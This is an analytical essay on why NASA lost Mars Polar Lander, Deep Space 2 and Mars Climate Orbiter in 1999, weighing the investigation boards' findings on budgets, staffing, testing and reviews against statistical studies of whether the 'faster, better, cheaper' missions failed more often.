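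The experts had about two months to cover the entire descent, and they had no particular reason to distrust this answer more than the others. The project had not done a fault tree for the whole spacecraft before launch, when engineers could still have turned each branch into a test. JPL also set up a "Red Team" to check the experts' work and the response to the orbiter's loss, but another layer of reviewers does not help much if they all depend on the project's own account of the software.

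### The other possible causes

The board considered 33 ways in which the lander could have failed. It called seven of them plausible, 24 "plausible but unsupported" and two implausible. These labels are not probabilities. In general, the board called a failure plausible if the design or testing was fragile and the lander had not used the relevant function successfully on the way to Mars. This standard makes it hard to rule out anything that a spacecraft does only once. Apart from the engine shutdown, the plausible causes were:

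| Possible cause | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Loss of control from the combined motion of engines, fuel and structure | Engineers had relied on simplified models, and together the simplifications could have used up the control margin |
| Loss of control because the lander's weight was off-centre | Fuel could move between the two tanks, by an uncertain amount |
| Heat shield pierced by a micrometeoroid | Low probability, though the models were uncertain |
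| Ground too steep, rocky or soft | The worst slopes were in a crater covering 5 to 10% of the landing area |
| Ground too rough for the lander and both probes | This would have required bad luck at three separate places |
| Parachute or backshell landing on the lander | A probability of about 1% |

In March 2000, Spaceflight Now covered another theory from outside the board, an anonymous claim published by the news agency UPI that the descent engines had failed their acceptance tests. Engineers did find, only after launch, that errors in the thermal design had left some doubt about whether the engines would be warm enough to start properly. But JPL concluded that the team had dealt with this problem satisfactorily before the landing, and it rated the engine testing as adequate.

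The touchdown fault stands out from the other possible causes on the list because it would almost certainly have destroyed the lander if the lander was still working at 40 metres. The main uncertainty is therefore whether it got that far. If it had a 90% chance of doing so (a figure chosen only for illustration), the probability that the touchdown fault was to blame would be about 90%, and all possible earlier failures would share the remaining 10%. The landing site and the parachute hardly affect this estimate, because the lander would already have hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

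### The missing telemetry

Even a weak signal during the descent could have shown how far the lander got. The project had decided that the lander would not send telemetry (data about its own condition) during this part of the mission. Its managers had ruled that they would spend nothing on work that did not directly help the lander land safely. A transmitter for the descent would not have done that, and senior managers at JPL and NASA Headquarters agreed to leave it out.

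The board called the decision to omit the transmitter "a defensible project decision, but an indefensible programmatic one". The project had to deliver a single lander on a very tight budget, and telemetry would not have saved it. But NASA intended to keep sending landers to Mars, and the next team needed to know what had gone wrong. The project would have paid for a transmitter that mostly benefited later missions. This is a reason for someone above the project to make such decisions, but the people above this project had approved the omission.

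Later searches failed to find the lander. Mars Global Surveyor photographed more than 300 square kilometres around the landing site, but the lander would have filled only one or two of nearly 150 million pixels. Researchers at Stanford University thought they had picked up a faint radio signal, but it came from their own receiver.

### How much the reconstruction proves

The board established that the software contained the fault, and tests showed that the legs regularly produced signals that would trigger it. The board said there was "little doubt" about the probable cause, but it could not prove that the fault was triggered on 3 December 1999. It acknowledged that no flight data supported the finding and that other causes remained possible.

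Later work gives some grounds for caution. NASA built Phoenix, which landed on Mars in 2008, largely from the lander meant for 2001. In *Working with a Team of Zealots & Skeptics*, Phoenix's project manager, Goldstein (2013), reports that reviews of the earlier failure left his team with 42 problems to resolve, and that further testing and analysis uncovered more than a dozen others in the landing system. One was that the connectors between the lander's casing and the cruise stage, which carried the lander to Mars, had too little margin at the temperatures expected when the two separated.

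A lander stuck to its cruise stage would also have kept the Deep Space 2 probes from separating, so one fault could account for all three losses. The Casani board considered a failed separation but found it unlikely, partly because the connectors had pulled apart properly in ground tests.

The Phoenix team also found that the discarded heat shield could confuse the landing radar. NASA/JPL's *Intense testing paved Phoenix road to Mars* (2008) quotes the chief engineer, Dara Sabahi, saying this would have been "a guaranteed failure" in flight. The board had rated a similar radar error as plausible but unsupported.

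These discoveries do not overturn the board's conclusion, because the evidence for the touchdown fault is still much stronger. Phoenix was not identical to Mars Polar Lander, and nobody has shown that either problem occurred in 1999. But it seems the earlier lander may have had several potentially fatal faults, and without flight data, investigators can only choose among the faults they know about.

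The uncertainty about how Mars Polar Lander was lost matters less for judging how well the project tested its spacecraft. The lander flew with a fault that would probably have destroyed it, and the project's tests and reviews had missed that fault. This would be true even if a micrometeoroid had destroyed the lander first. It is much harder to say which change would have caught the fault. Repeating the leg test or inviting the sensor engineer to the walkthrough might have been enough.

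### Deep Space 2

According to the mission paper *Deep Space 2*, the two probes weighed 2.4 kg each and were designed to hit Mars at about 190 metres per second, without a parachute or engines. On impact, each probe's brittle shell would shatter and the probe would split in two. The front part would bury itself up to 0.6 metres deep and look for water, while the rear part stayed at the surface with the batteries and radio, connected to the front by a flexible cable. Engineers designed the rear part to withstand a shock of about 60,000 times Earth's gravity. NASA's main aim was to find out whether such small, tough devices could work.

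JPL ran more than 50 impact tests for Deep Space 2, mostly on separate parts or representative models. The electronics were off during these tests, and engineers inspected them before and after. The team had also planned to impact-test a complete probe with its power on. Managers dropped that test midway through the project because time was short and they thought the test probe would be more useful in a nondestructive test. The team discussed the decision openly at a risk review in June 1998, and senior managers at JPL and NASA Headquarters agreed to it.

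This was a different kind of failure from the lander's. Nobody on the lander project seems to have known that the touchdown logic was untested against brief false signals, whereas the people in charge of Deep Space 2 knew what they were leaving out. The missing test was also only part of what they left unchecked. JPL found several other gaps:

- **Radio:** The team abandoned its first radio design late in the project and replaced it with one based on mobile phone technology. The new radio was not ready in time for an impact test as a complete working unit.
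- **Batteries:** The batteries that flew arrived too late for impact testing. Engineers relied on tests of an earlier batch, in which one of eight cells suffered damage but kept working.
- **Antenna:** Nobody tested it in air as thin as that of Mars, where a strong electric field at its sharp tips could break down the surrounding gas and weaken the signal.
- **Shell:** JPL had no suitable air gun for firing a probe and its shell together into the ground, so engineers fired the rear part at a flat plate of shell material instead.

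The probes also could not be switched on after technicians attached them to the spacecraft at the launch site, so nobody could check their condition before or during the flight. The power switch was sensitive enough to turn on by accident, which happened once during final assembly. The team noticed before the batteries had drained much and took precautions, but could not correct the circuit.

The board found four plausible explanations for the probes' silence. Both could have bounced off hard ground, perhaps because a layer of loose dust had made it slippery. Their electronics or batteries could have broken on impact. The thin air could have disabled their antennas. A probe could also have come to rest on its side with its antenna near the ground, though this would have had to happen to both probes separately. A random faulty part is unlikely to explain the silence, since both probes would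 have needed to have one.

The board could not single out any of these possibilities, because it had nothing comparable to the tests of the lander's legs. The project had not tested how a complete, powered probe behaved on impact or how the antenna performed in Martian air. By skipping those tests, managers had accepted a higher risk of failure and made it harder to learn from a failure.

The Deep Space 2 team argued for launching without a radio test because the mission was an experiment with ten risky technologies, and the team thought that waiting for the test would mean missing its ride on Mars Polar Lander. It presented this reasoning at three project reviews, and two groups of technical peers accepted it. The Young team, officially the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), disagreed and judged that the probes had been inadequately tested and were not ready for launch.

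The Young team seems to have had the better argument, mainly because there was no good substitute for the missing test. Engineers can often use calculations instead, but the Casani board noted that calculations are unreliable for such violent impacts and that only testing is dependable. The mission's purpose also counts against the decision to fly without the test. A failed experiment can still be worthwhile if people learn from it, but with no complete test on the ground and no data from Mars, NASA could not tell which technologies had failed, or whether any had. The project still had a spare radio, kept for investigating problems after the landing, and the board recommended giving it the impact test that the flight radios had missed.

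## What the boards found about money, staff and review

The Young team traced both Mars '98 losses to limits NASA set before the spacecraft were built. The launch date, rocket, instruments and cost were all fixed, so only margin and risk could change, and the team thought the project had too little margin from the start.

People had chosen all of the four limits except the launch date, which depended on the positions of the planets. The team noted in its full report for NASA that two of the chosen limits changed slightly. The project got some relief on the rocket, but the scientific payload grew, which used up margin.

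Deep Space 1, a technology test that JPL launched in 1998, also had too little margin. But its launch date did not depend on a planet's position, so its managers could delay the launch by several months. They also dropped some of its goals. The mission succeeded, and the Young team thought it would have run excessive risks without those changes.

This argument alone does not show that Mars '98 was short of money. If projects could save money by cutting waste, as Goldin proposed, a low budget need not reduce margin. The team therefore compared the project's costs with those of similar missions.

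### Two spacecraft for the price of one

Mars '98 cost about $190 million to develop, in 1999 dollars and without launch or operations. Pathfinder had cost about $200 million. Mars Global Surveyor, a single orbiter, had cost about $250 million, including the estimated value of equipment inherited from Mars Observer. So Mars '98 had to deliver both an orbiter and a lander, with about three times as much science, for slightly less than Pathfinder had cost.

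| Development cost, millions of 1999 dollars | Pathfinder | Mars '98 |
|---|---|---|
| Project management | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparing for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Science and instruments | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | None |
| Other | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 196 | 188 |

Mars '98 spent far more than Pathfinder on instruments and about half as much on management and mission engineering. Raising those two items to Pathfinder's level would have cost $10 million, about 5% of the total, though two spacecraft would probably have needed more.

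The team estimated that the project was underfunded by at least 30%, even after allowing for the savings from developing two spacecraft together. The project therefore needed at least $245 million if the 30% is a share of its actual budget, or at least $270 million if it is a share of the proper one. The estimate is more a judgement than a calculation, because it relies heavily on Pathfinder as the standard. If Pathfinder succeeded partly by luck, the real shortfall was larger.

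Responsibility for the shortage is unclear. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, pointed out that Congress had given NASA's space science programmes more than the agency requested in five of the previous six years. But the American Institute of Physics's *Second Science Committee Hearing on NASA’s Mars Failures* (2000) notes that Congress and the White House had sharply cut NASA's overall budgets during the 1990s and repeatedly told Goldin to do more with less.

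Lockheed Martin also made the problem worse by bidding low. *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures* (Harwood, 2000) reports that Young called the company's proposal "aggressive" and held it responsible for a significant part of the failures. The company did not profit from its bid. SpaceRef's *NASA Advisors Explain Mars Mission Failures to a Concerned Congress* reports Casani's testimony that the company's contract grew from $75–85 million to $122 million because of risk-management changes. Lockheed Martin also put most of its possible fee of $12–13 million into the work and returned the last $2 million after the losses. The cost of the contractor's share was therefore less fixed than the Young team's argument suggests, although the project as a whole still had very little to spend.

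### Too little spare mass

The choice of rocket also left the lander short of mass margin. The lander's rocket could send 565 kg to Mars, compared with 950 kg for Pathfinder's. At the preliminary design review, which takes place before engineers work out the details of a design, the lander had a margin of 15%, or about 85 kg of the rocket's limit, and the engineers already expected to use up some of it. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000), the Casani board thought that a prudent margin at that stage would have been at least 25%, or about 141 kg.

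The lander got light enough to launch, but engineers and managers spent time reducing its weight that they could have spent working on its risks. The review was a natural point to ask for a larger rocket or fewer instruments. NASA and the project went ahead without either, which the board said left the development in "an unquantified state of risk".

### About ten people at JPL

JPL managed the project with about ten technical and management staff and relied on Lockheed Martin's managers for daily supervision. Part-time consultants and some JPL specialists helped, but the managers of JPL's permanent engineering departments were essentially uninvolved. The Casani board wrote that this departed from JPL's usual practice and that JPL had accepted it to stay within the budget.

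The Stephenson board found much the same in its second report for NASA. To reduce costs, the project's managers had chosen not to fully involve JPL's technical divisions. The board thought specialists in areas such as propulsion, navigation and flight software could have spotted problems and alerted senior managers. This is plausible but hard to prove, since more than 50 JPL experts looked at the lander late in its flight and missed the touchdown fault. But specialists who joined during development would have had more time and could have asked for tests while the lander was still on the ground.

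JPL also had few experienced managers to spare. Within three years it went from running one to four projects at a time to running 10 to 15, while many of its best project managers retired. In its summary for NASA, the Young team described the managers of Mars '98 and Deep Space 2 as competent but inexperienced, and faulted senior managers for not helping them enough. Deep Space 1 also had an inexperienced manager, but JPL's senior managers stepped in to help.

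At Lockheed Martin, many of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. The company had also hired or assigned too few people early in the project, which added to the schedule pressure. The Young team thought this pressure led to inadequate analysis and testing. The Casani board emphasised that it also led groups to stop keeping each other properly informed and left people too little time to think through the side effects of their daily decisions.

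In many key technical areas, one person did the work alone. None of these people left during development, but the board still considered it a major problem that they had no colleagues to discuss the work with. This may have contributed to the touchdown fault. If the only engineer who knows a sensor well misses a software walkthrough, nobody there can explain how the sensor behaves.

The cuts continued after launch. According to the Stephenson board, the Mars Surveyor Program gave its operations project more work while reducing the project's staff and money, and the project did not challenge this. One result was that the orbiter's two navigators were overworked.

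### Reviews and the closing of concerns

The Mars '98 project held many reviews but never wrote a review plan. The Casani board judged most of the reviews thorough, and the main ones identified most of the technical problems that the board later described. The process failed afterwards, when somebody had to decide whether the project had dealt with each concern.

A staff member tracked every action the reviewers requested, obtained a written answer and made sure the usual people approved it. The project closed every action before launch, but usually on the basis of Lockheed Martin's answers, without asking the reviewers or any other independent expert whether those answers were adequate. Lockheed Martin did not ask anyone outside the project to check them either.

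The Casani board reviewed some of the closed actions related to possible causes of the loss. It found that reviewers had raised the right concerns, but the project had not always resolved them. A manager who looked only at the number of open actions would have missed the unresolved concerns.

JPL normally chose a technical expert from outside a project to chair its reviews, but on Mars '98 the project's own Flight System Manager chaired all the reviews of the spacecraft's subsystems. The board thought this may have contributed to the weak closures. A manager who has to deliver a spacecraft on time can, in good faith, accept an answer that an outsider would question.

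When reviewers met to approve the detailed design of the propulsion system, engineers had not developed its heating design far enough to be evaluated. The project should have held a second review later but never did. According to the board, that review could have revealed the heating problems that engineers discovered only after launch.

The board called the limits of the closure process "probably an unintended consequence of project funding limitations". The project had about ten people at JPL, so there may have been nobody free to check the answers.

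### Calculations in place of tests

To save money, the project allowed engineers to use analysis and computer models in place of tests. It also told them to reuse existing equipment where possible and to resist changes that did not clearly help the mission. The Casani board considered these rules sound on the whole, but objected that the project sometimes relied on models that nobody had properly validated.

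The project used descent engines that switched on and off in pulses, which saved the cost of developing a valve to vary their thrust. But the pulsed engines made the lander harder to control, and the board thought the project should have done more analysis and testing to deal with the added risk.

The board also assessed how well engineers had checked 44 of the lander's functions, from surviving the launch to communicating from the surface. It rated the checks inadequate for 14 of them, whereas a project would normally expect to launch with none. Sorting its ratings by method gives this result:

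| How engineers checked the function | Functions | Inadequate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 27 | 5 |
| Analysis | 13 | 8 |
| Similarity to an earlier design | 2 | 0 |
| No check | 2 | 1 |

The board found fault with more than half of the analyses but fewer than a fifth of the tests. This does not prove that tests would have been better, because engineers tend to use analysis for whatever is hardest to test, such as fuel moving between the tanks during descent. Testing was not always reliable either, since the five inadequate tests included the one for the touchdown sensors.

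### How Headquarters and JPL misread each other

JPL could have told NASA Headquarters if the money was not enough, but the Young team found that the two never properly discussed the issue because each misread what the other wanted.

Headquarters gave JPL objectives, requirements and constraints for the Mars missions. JPL's managers took these as orders about the rocket, cost, schedule and performance, and believed that no cost increase was possible. They wanted to promote the programme and stay on good terms with headquarters, their customer, so they expressed support without giving a rigorous account of the risks. Headquarters took this as agreement that the plan was realistic.

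Something similar can happen when a couple tell a builder they would like a new kitchen by June for £20,000. The couple think they are opening a discussion, but the builder thinks the figures are final. The builder wants the job and says it sounds like a great project, so the couple conclude that £20,000 is enough.

JPL and its contractor, Lockheed Martin, worked well together from day to day, but Lockheed Martin's senior managers never formally told JPL about the growing risks or the departures from normal practice.

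The Young team also thought that Headquarters had been rigid about unrealistic limits and did not seem receptive to bad news, so JPL's managers may not have misunderstood their customer. JPL and Lockheed Martin were also worried about losing business, which gave them a reason to accept goals they might otherwise have questioned.

NASA's leaders accepted some of the blame. Harwood reports that Weiler, the head of space science, said NASA had asked JPL to "do the impossible" and had "pushed them too far". Goldin told a House subcommittee that he was at fault for not setting parameters for faster, better, cheaper, according to Nextgov's *NASA defends failures* (2000). "Good people were violating good common sense," he said. These admissions were frank, but both men were also defending the policy, and it was easier for them to admit that they had pushed it too far than that it was a bad idea.

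Young told Congress that the people on the project had at first described Mars '98 as lean and efficient, according to SpaceRef. They saw the wider problems only as the list of risks grew during the investigation, so they may not have thought they were hiding anything. Better communication with Headquarters would not have helped much with risks they had not recognised themselves.

### From pressure to failure

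Showing that pressure caused the loss of a spacecraft requires linking the budget or schedule to a particular decision, and that decision to a fault or a missed check. The evidence for these links varies widely. In the table, "recorded" means a board found that people made the choice at least partly to save money or time. "Consistent" means that pressure would explain what happened, and an investigator may have thought so, but there is no record of a decision made for that reason. "Undocumented" means that no specific evidence connects what happened to money or time.

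| What happened | Evidence of a link to money or time | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| JPL managed the project with about ten people | JPL accepted this to stay within the budget | Recorded |
| The project did not fully involve JPL's technical divisions | Its managers wanted to reduce costs | Recorded |
| A separate project took over operations at launch | JPL created it to reduce costs | Recorded |
| Lockheed Martin's staff worked 60 to 80 hours a week | The company needed to finish on schedule with the staff it had | Recorded |
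| The lander sent no data during its descent | The project would not spend money on anything that did not help it land | Recorded |
| Deep Space 2 flew without a powered impact test | Managers cited cost, schedule and a better use for the test probe | Recorded |
| One person covered each of many key areas | The Casani board blamed tight funding | Consistent |
| Nobody independent checked many of the closures | The Casani board thought funding was probably the reason | Consistent |
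| Engineers did not repeat the lander's leg test after rewiring the sensors | The Young team included incomplete testing among the corners cut under pressure | Consistent |
| Nobody caught the orbiter's units error | Casani told Congress that too few people were cross-checking the work | Consistent |
| The orbiter's team had no fifth correction ready | The Young team linked poor preparation for operations to thin margins | Consistent |
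| Programmers used the wrong units | The Stephenson board blamed inexperience and poor training | Undocumented |
| Engineers left the touchdown rule out of the software specification | None | Undocumented |
| The navigators did not file a formal anomaly report | The Stephenson board blamed a lack of discipline | Undocumented |

The best-documented links are between the budget and how JPL organised the project. The evidence linking the budget to the failures themselves is weaker. Managers openly left out the lander's telemetry and the Deep Space 2 impact test, but telemetry would not have saved the lander, and nobody knows why the probes went silent. The units error destroyed the orbiter, and the touchdown fault probably destroyed the lander. Both began as ordinary mistakes with no recorded connection to money.

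Pressure therefore better explains why nobody caught the mistakes than why people made them. The evidence for this is good but circumstantial. Engineers rarely write down that they skipped a check because they were busy, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that pressure played no part. The investigations also had gaps. According to SpaceRef, neither Casani's board nor Young's team interviewed anyone from the safety and mission assurance office at NASA Headquarters, because they concentrated on people who had worked directly on the project.

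### Whether money or discipline mattered more

The boards emphasised different problems. The Young team called inadequate funding the "dominant" problem of Mars '98. The Stephenson board acknowledged significant cuts to funding and staff but wrote that, "more importantly", the programme had not been disciplined enough in developing, checking and operating the spacecraft.

The Stephenson board also compared eight investigations and studies, including its own. Weak reviews, poor risk management and insufficient testing each came up in six, while cost or schedule came up in only two. This gives the board's view some support, but the comparison counts what investigators chose to write about. An investigator who finds that a project skipped a test may not ask whether the project had the time and money to run it.

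Most of the politicians who spoke about the failures blamed management. Senator Bill Frist called management "the real culprit" in his prepared statement for a March 2000 hearing, but when he spoke he said only that it "may be" the culprit, according to the transcript in the U.S. Senate's *NASA Management Problems* (2003). In the House, Sensenbrenner argued that more money or people would not fix bad management, and Dana Rohrabacher called such solutions "an easy way out", according to AIP's *House Science Committee Holds Hearing on Mars Missions* (2000).

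House appropriators went further in a statement that SpaceNews carried, reducing the Young team's findings to a failure to communicate, "having nothing to do with money". But they also criticised NASA for rushing to meet inflexible schedules, and warned that its managers were already stretched, so it might have to cancel projects unless the Senate passed some extra funding.

NASA officials partly blamed tight budgets and the loss of experienced managers, according to CBS News' *Q&A On NASA's Failures*. But Goldin told the House in June that "money is not the magic ingredient", and that he did not plan to ask for more. Congress had approved NASA's budgets and Goldin had become known for cutting costs, so neither had much incentive to conclude that the missions had been underfunded.

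At the April hearing, a representative asked Casani how a shortage of money could have caused the confusion over units. Casani replied that too few people were checking one another's work, and that money was not the problem. But the two explanations overlap, because a project has to pay the people who do the checking.

Two people who had run cheap missions, Alan Binder of the successful Lunar Prospector and Pedro Rustan of Clementine, made a stronger case against spending more. They told the House in June that more funding and oversight would make NASA slow and expensive again. They wanted experienced staff, one seasoned manager in charge throughout, extensive testing and few reviews. The experience of Mars '98, which held many reviews without much benefit, supports their view on reviews.

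But they also wanted NASA to freeze a mission's requirements early. When Goldin objected that NASA needed the flexibility to change them, Rustan said that the agency could not add requirements and still hold down cost and schedule: "You can't have it all." His point is close to the Young team's argument about fixed limits.

Mars '98 skipped some steps that would have taken little effort. The navigators could have filed an anomaly report in an afternoon, and the project could have sent each answer back to the reviewer who had raised the concern. The Young team wrote that Mars '98 "did the best that could be done with the limited resources", which seems too generous given how little effort some of these steps required.

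Other kinds of discipline would have revealed the shortage of money without removing it. If Mars '98 had followed JPL's normal practices in full, it would have needed more people and tests than it could pay for, and its managers would probably have found this out well before launch. Goldin similarly told the Senate that some managers had not used risk-management tools that would have shown them that their budgets, schedules and performance margins were inadequate. The Stephenson board recommended that a project in that position obtain more money or consider cancellation, but JPL's managers had believed they could not get more money.

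## Whether fast and cheap missions failed more often

NASA's cheap missions of the 1990s probably did fail more often than its expensive ones, but with so few missions, much of the difference could be luck. It is harder to show that short schedules or small budgets caused the failures. Testing the boards' account of Mars '98 means comparing the project with other missions, including successful ones.

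### What eight inquiries had in common

The Stephenson board's comparison of eight inquiries, in its second report for NASA, records which of 29 themes each one raised. Four of the inquiries dealt with particular spacecraft:

- Mars Climate Orbiter
- Lewis, a satellite that went into a spin and fell back into the atmosphere in 1997
- WIRE, a small telescope that lost its coolant within days of its launch in 1999
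- SOHO, a solar observatory that controllers lost contact with for a time in 1998

The others were Spear's study and broader reviews of Boeing's rockets, mission success at Lockheed Martin, and the Space Shuttle.

| Theme | All eight inquiries | The four on particular spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 6 | 3 |
| Risk management | 6 | 3 |
| Testing, simulation, verification and validation | 6 | 3 |
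| Communication | 5 | 3 |
| Staffing | 3 | 2 |
| Safety or quality culture | 3 | 1 |
| Cost or schedule | 2 | 1 |
| Overconfidence | 2 | 1 |

Only the Lewis inquiry and Spear's study have an entry for cost or schedule, but two is probably an undercount. SOHO's investigators found that staff had put off a recommended review because other tasks had priority, and that nobody had recognised the risk of overloading the operations team. The board filed these points under testing and staffing. It took most of the orbiter's entries from its own first report, which did not cover the budget. If SOHO and the orbiter are included, money or time came up in four of the eight.

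Most of these inquiries also began because something had gone wrong, so the table is a poor guide to what causes failure. If six out of every eight successful projects had weak reviews too, weak reviews would not help anyone predict which missions would fail.

### Three successes and three failures

The Young team avoided part of this problem by studying successes as well as failures. Its summary for NASA compared Mars Global Surveyor, Pathfinder and Deep Space 1 with the two Mars '98 spacecraft and Deep Space 2.

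| | Global Surveyor and Pathfinder | Deep Space 1 | Mars '98 | Deep Space 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | Experienced | Inexperienced, with help from senior managers | Inexperienced | Inexperienced |
| One manager responsible throughout | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Margin | Adequate | Too little, until managers cut goals and delayed the launch | Too little | Too little |
| Use of JPL's expertise | Effective | Effective to some degree | Much reduced | Inadequate |
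| Testing, review and other sound practice | Rigorous | Mixed | Significant departures | Departures so large that the probes were not ready |

This fits the boards' account well, but six missions are too few to prove much. If three of the six share a trait, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they happen to be the three that succeeded, and the team looked at several traits. The orbiter and the lander came from the same project, so they are closer to one case than two. The team also already knew which missions had worked when it judged whether their margins had been adequate.

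Reviewers disagree even about which missions succeeded. The Young team called Global Surveyor "an extraordinary success", but *Evaluating Small Satellites* (Mosher, Bitten and colleagues, 1999) counts it as a partial failure because a solar panel fault delayed its move into its working orbit and its steerable antenna got stuck.

### Bearden's test for missions that are too fast or too cheap

In May 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space projects, presented a much larger comparison. He used data on more than 40 American spacecraft launched between 1990 and 1999 to work out how much time and money a spacecraft of a given complexity usually took. A project that got far less of either than usual might be too fast or too cheap.

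Bearden measured complexity with 21 parameters, such as mass, power and data rate. He ranked the spacecraft on each one, so a spacecraft with more power than 80% of the others scored about 0.8 for power. The average of the 21 scores gave a complexity index, x, which ran from 0 for the simplest spacecraft to 1 for the most complex. Smart, Fryer and Born, in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*, reproduce the curves he fitted to the data:

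- Cost in millions of 1997 dollars = 2.2258 × e^(3.9235x)
- Development time in months = 20.442 × e^(1.2412x)

The curves predict that the simplest spacecraft would cost about $2 million and take about 20 months, and that the most complex would cost about $113 million and take about 71 months. The cost curve accounts for 80% of the variation in cost between missions (R² = 0.80), and the schedule curve accounts for 46% of the variation in schedule.

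Mars Polar Lander had a complexity of about 0.77. For that value, the curves give a cost of about $46 million (2.2258 × e^3.02) and a schedule of about 53 months (20.442 × e^0.96). The mission actually cost $78 million and took 30 months, so by this test it was rushed but not short of money. The table applies the same calculation to other missions, with complexity values from Smart and colleagues' reconstruction of the index.

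| Mission | Complexity | Cost, curve and actual ($ million) | Months, curve and actual | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | 0.77 | 46 and 78 | 53 and 30 | Lost |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | 0.89 | 74 and 78 | 62 and 30 | Lost |
| Mars Pathfinder | 0.73 | 39 and 135 | 51 and 36 | Succeeded |
| Mars Global Surveyor | 1.00 | 113 and 111 | 71 and 18 | Succeeded, with faults |
| Deep Space 1 | 0.90 | 76 and 83 | 62 and 33 | Succeeded |
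| WIRE | 0.55 | 19 and 22 | 41 and 24 | Lost |
| TRACE | 0.55 | 19 and 21 | 40 and 24 | Succeeded |

The missions' schedules do little to distinguish the failures from the successes. All nine planetary missions in the list took less time than the curve predicts. Global Surveyor took a quarter of the predicted time and still worked, though it had the advantage of equipment inherited from Mars Observer. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center built two small telescopes, TRACE and WIRE, in 24 months each, for almost the same money and at almost the same complexity, but TRACE worked and WIRE was a total loss.

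The cost column seems to contradict the Young team, which thought Mars '98 was at least 30% underfunded. The two comparisons use different yardsticks, though. The Young team measured the project against Pathfinder, which cost about three and a half times what Bearden's curve gives for it. The curve also includes many small military and university satellites that stayed close to Earth, so a planetary spacecraft can match it and still be short of money. (The list gives the same cost for both Mars '98 spacecraft, so somebody apparently just split the joint bill in half.)

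### Goddard's reply

Bearden's findings did not match Goddard's experience of running small missions, so in July 2000 Goddard analysts tried to reproduce them. They lacked data for two of the missions. They also used 14 parameters instead of 21, because some of the original parameters measured nearly the same thing. Cost still rose with complexity, with an R² of 0.66. For schedule the R² fell to 0.07, so complexity explained almost none of the variation in development time. Only about half of the failed missions had cost less or taken less time than average for their complexity, as one would expect if being below average had no effect on failure.

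Smart and colleagues also argued that Bearden should not have pooled NASA missions with non-NASA ones, which made up about half of his sample and tended to be smaller, simpler and shorter. Pooling two unlike groups can create a correlation that neither group has. In their made-up example, complexity and cost are unrelated among four simple, cheap spacecraft and among four complex, expensive ones, but the correlation across all eight is 95%. When they removed the non-NASA missions from an approximate copy of Bearden's cost data, the R² dropped from 0.78 to 0.51.

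These are good criticisms, and they make it hard to rely on Bearden's schedule curve. But Goddard's own replacement has a similar weakness. Its analysts used logistic regression, a method that turns a mission's characteristics into a probability of success. They based it on cost, schedule, complexity, reliability and the use of new technology, and sorted 55 NASA missions into three zones:

| Predicted chance of success | Missions | Failures |
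|---|---|---|
| 80% or more ("fly") | 42 | 1 |
| 51 to 79% ("caution") | 7 | 2 |
| 50% or less ("no-fly") | 6 | 3 |

This result is less impressive than it looks because the model had six adjustable factors and the data included only six failures. A model that flexible can fit almost any six failures, and the analysts did not test it on missions left out of the fitting. Goddard also had an interest in the answer, since much of its work came from the policy. The analysts fairly concluded that their results "do not invalidate" faster, better, cheaper, but the results don't vindicate it either.

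Later versions of Bearden's curves fit better. Bitten (2008), in *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*, gives an R² of 0.90 for cost and 0.72 for schedule, using data from two decades. But R² measures only how closely cost or schedule follows complexity, not whether projects that got less money or time than usual for their complexity were more likely to fail. Bitten also reports that the NASA missions that had failed or run into trouble by 2000 had an average complexity of 93%, compared with 58% for the successful ones. Goddard, however, found little connection between complexity and failure.

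### The two Mars rovers

NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers soon provided a test of Bearden's approach. In 2003 they were about to launch after roughly 33 months of development. According to The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?*, the project had a complexity of 0.81, and successful missions that complex had usually taken 80 to 90 months. Aviation Week, which published the study, wrote that the project "sits in a sea of red dots of failure." Both rovers landed safely in January 2004 and far outlasted their planned 90 days.

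This does not refute the warning, since a mission with a high risk of failure can still succeed. Bearden had also been less worried about funding for the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER). "MER is very fast, but we think NASA funded it adequately," he told the magazine. According to Bitten, managers used the money to hire people early, run double and triple shifts and build extra test equipment, and the cost grew from $299 million to $420 million.

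The rovers' success fits the Young team's argument about margin better than a simple rule that fast missions fail. Their launch date was fixed, as it had been for Mars '98, but their budget could grow when problems appeared. It rose by 40%, an increase the managers of Mars '98 could not have expected to get. But the rovers shared a design and a team, so their two successes should count as only one more case.

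### Fixed launch dates

Bitten also compares ten planetary missions with 56 that stayed in Earth orbit. This comparison is relevant to schedule pressure because most planetary missions cannot launch a few months late, while Earth-orbiting satellites usually can.

| | Planetary | Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Average schedule growth | 3.9% | 38.3% |
| Succeeded | 30% | 84% |
| Partly succeeded | 40% | 7% |
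| Total loss | 30% | 9% |

The slide describes the planetary missions as having trouble "twice as often", but by its own percentages, 70% and 16%, they had trouble more than four times as often. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. If the 16 troubled missions had been distributed at random among the 66, seven or more would have been planetary only about one time in a thousand. The evidence is much weaker for total losses alone, where chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the actual one about 9% of the time.

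In some cases, Earth-orbiting projects probably used their delays to fix problems that planetary projects had to launch with, as Deep Space 1 suggests. But planetary missions are also harder. They travel farther, often have to do something risky on arrival, and score higher on Bearden's index. These figures cannot separate the effect of deadlines from that of mission difficulty.

### Counting the policy's failures

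The success rate of faster, better, cheaper depends heavily on which missions people count. Goldin told senators in April 2000 that NASA had launched 146 payloads in eight years and that all but ten missions had succeeded, according to Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000). That is a success rate of about 93% for everything NASA launched. The historian Howard McCurdy counted only the 16 missions flown under the slogan, and Ward reports that he found ten successes, or 63%. Nine of the first ten missions succeeded, but only one of the last six did.

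A success rate of 63% is hard to judge without knowing how the older, more expensive missions did. Mosher and colleagues, who also worked at the Aerospace Corporation, made that comparison shortly before the Mars losses, using 28 NASA science missions, ten traditional and 18 cheap.

| | Traditional | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost (1998 dollars) | $654 million | $96 million |
| Average development time | 7.1 years | 3.6 years |
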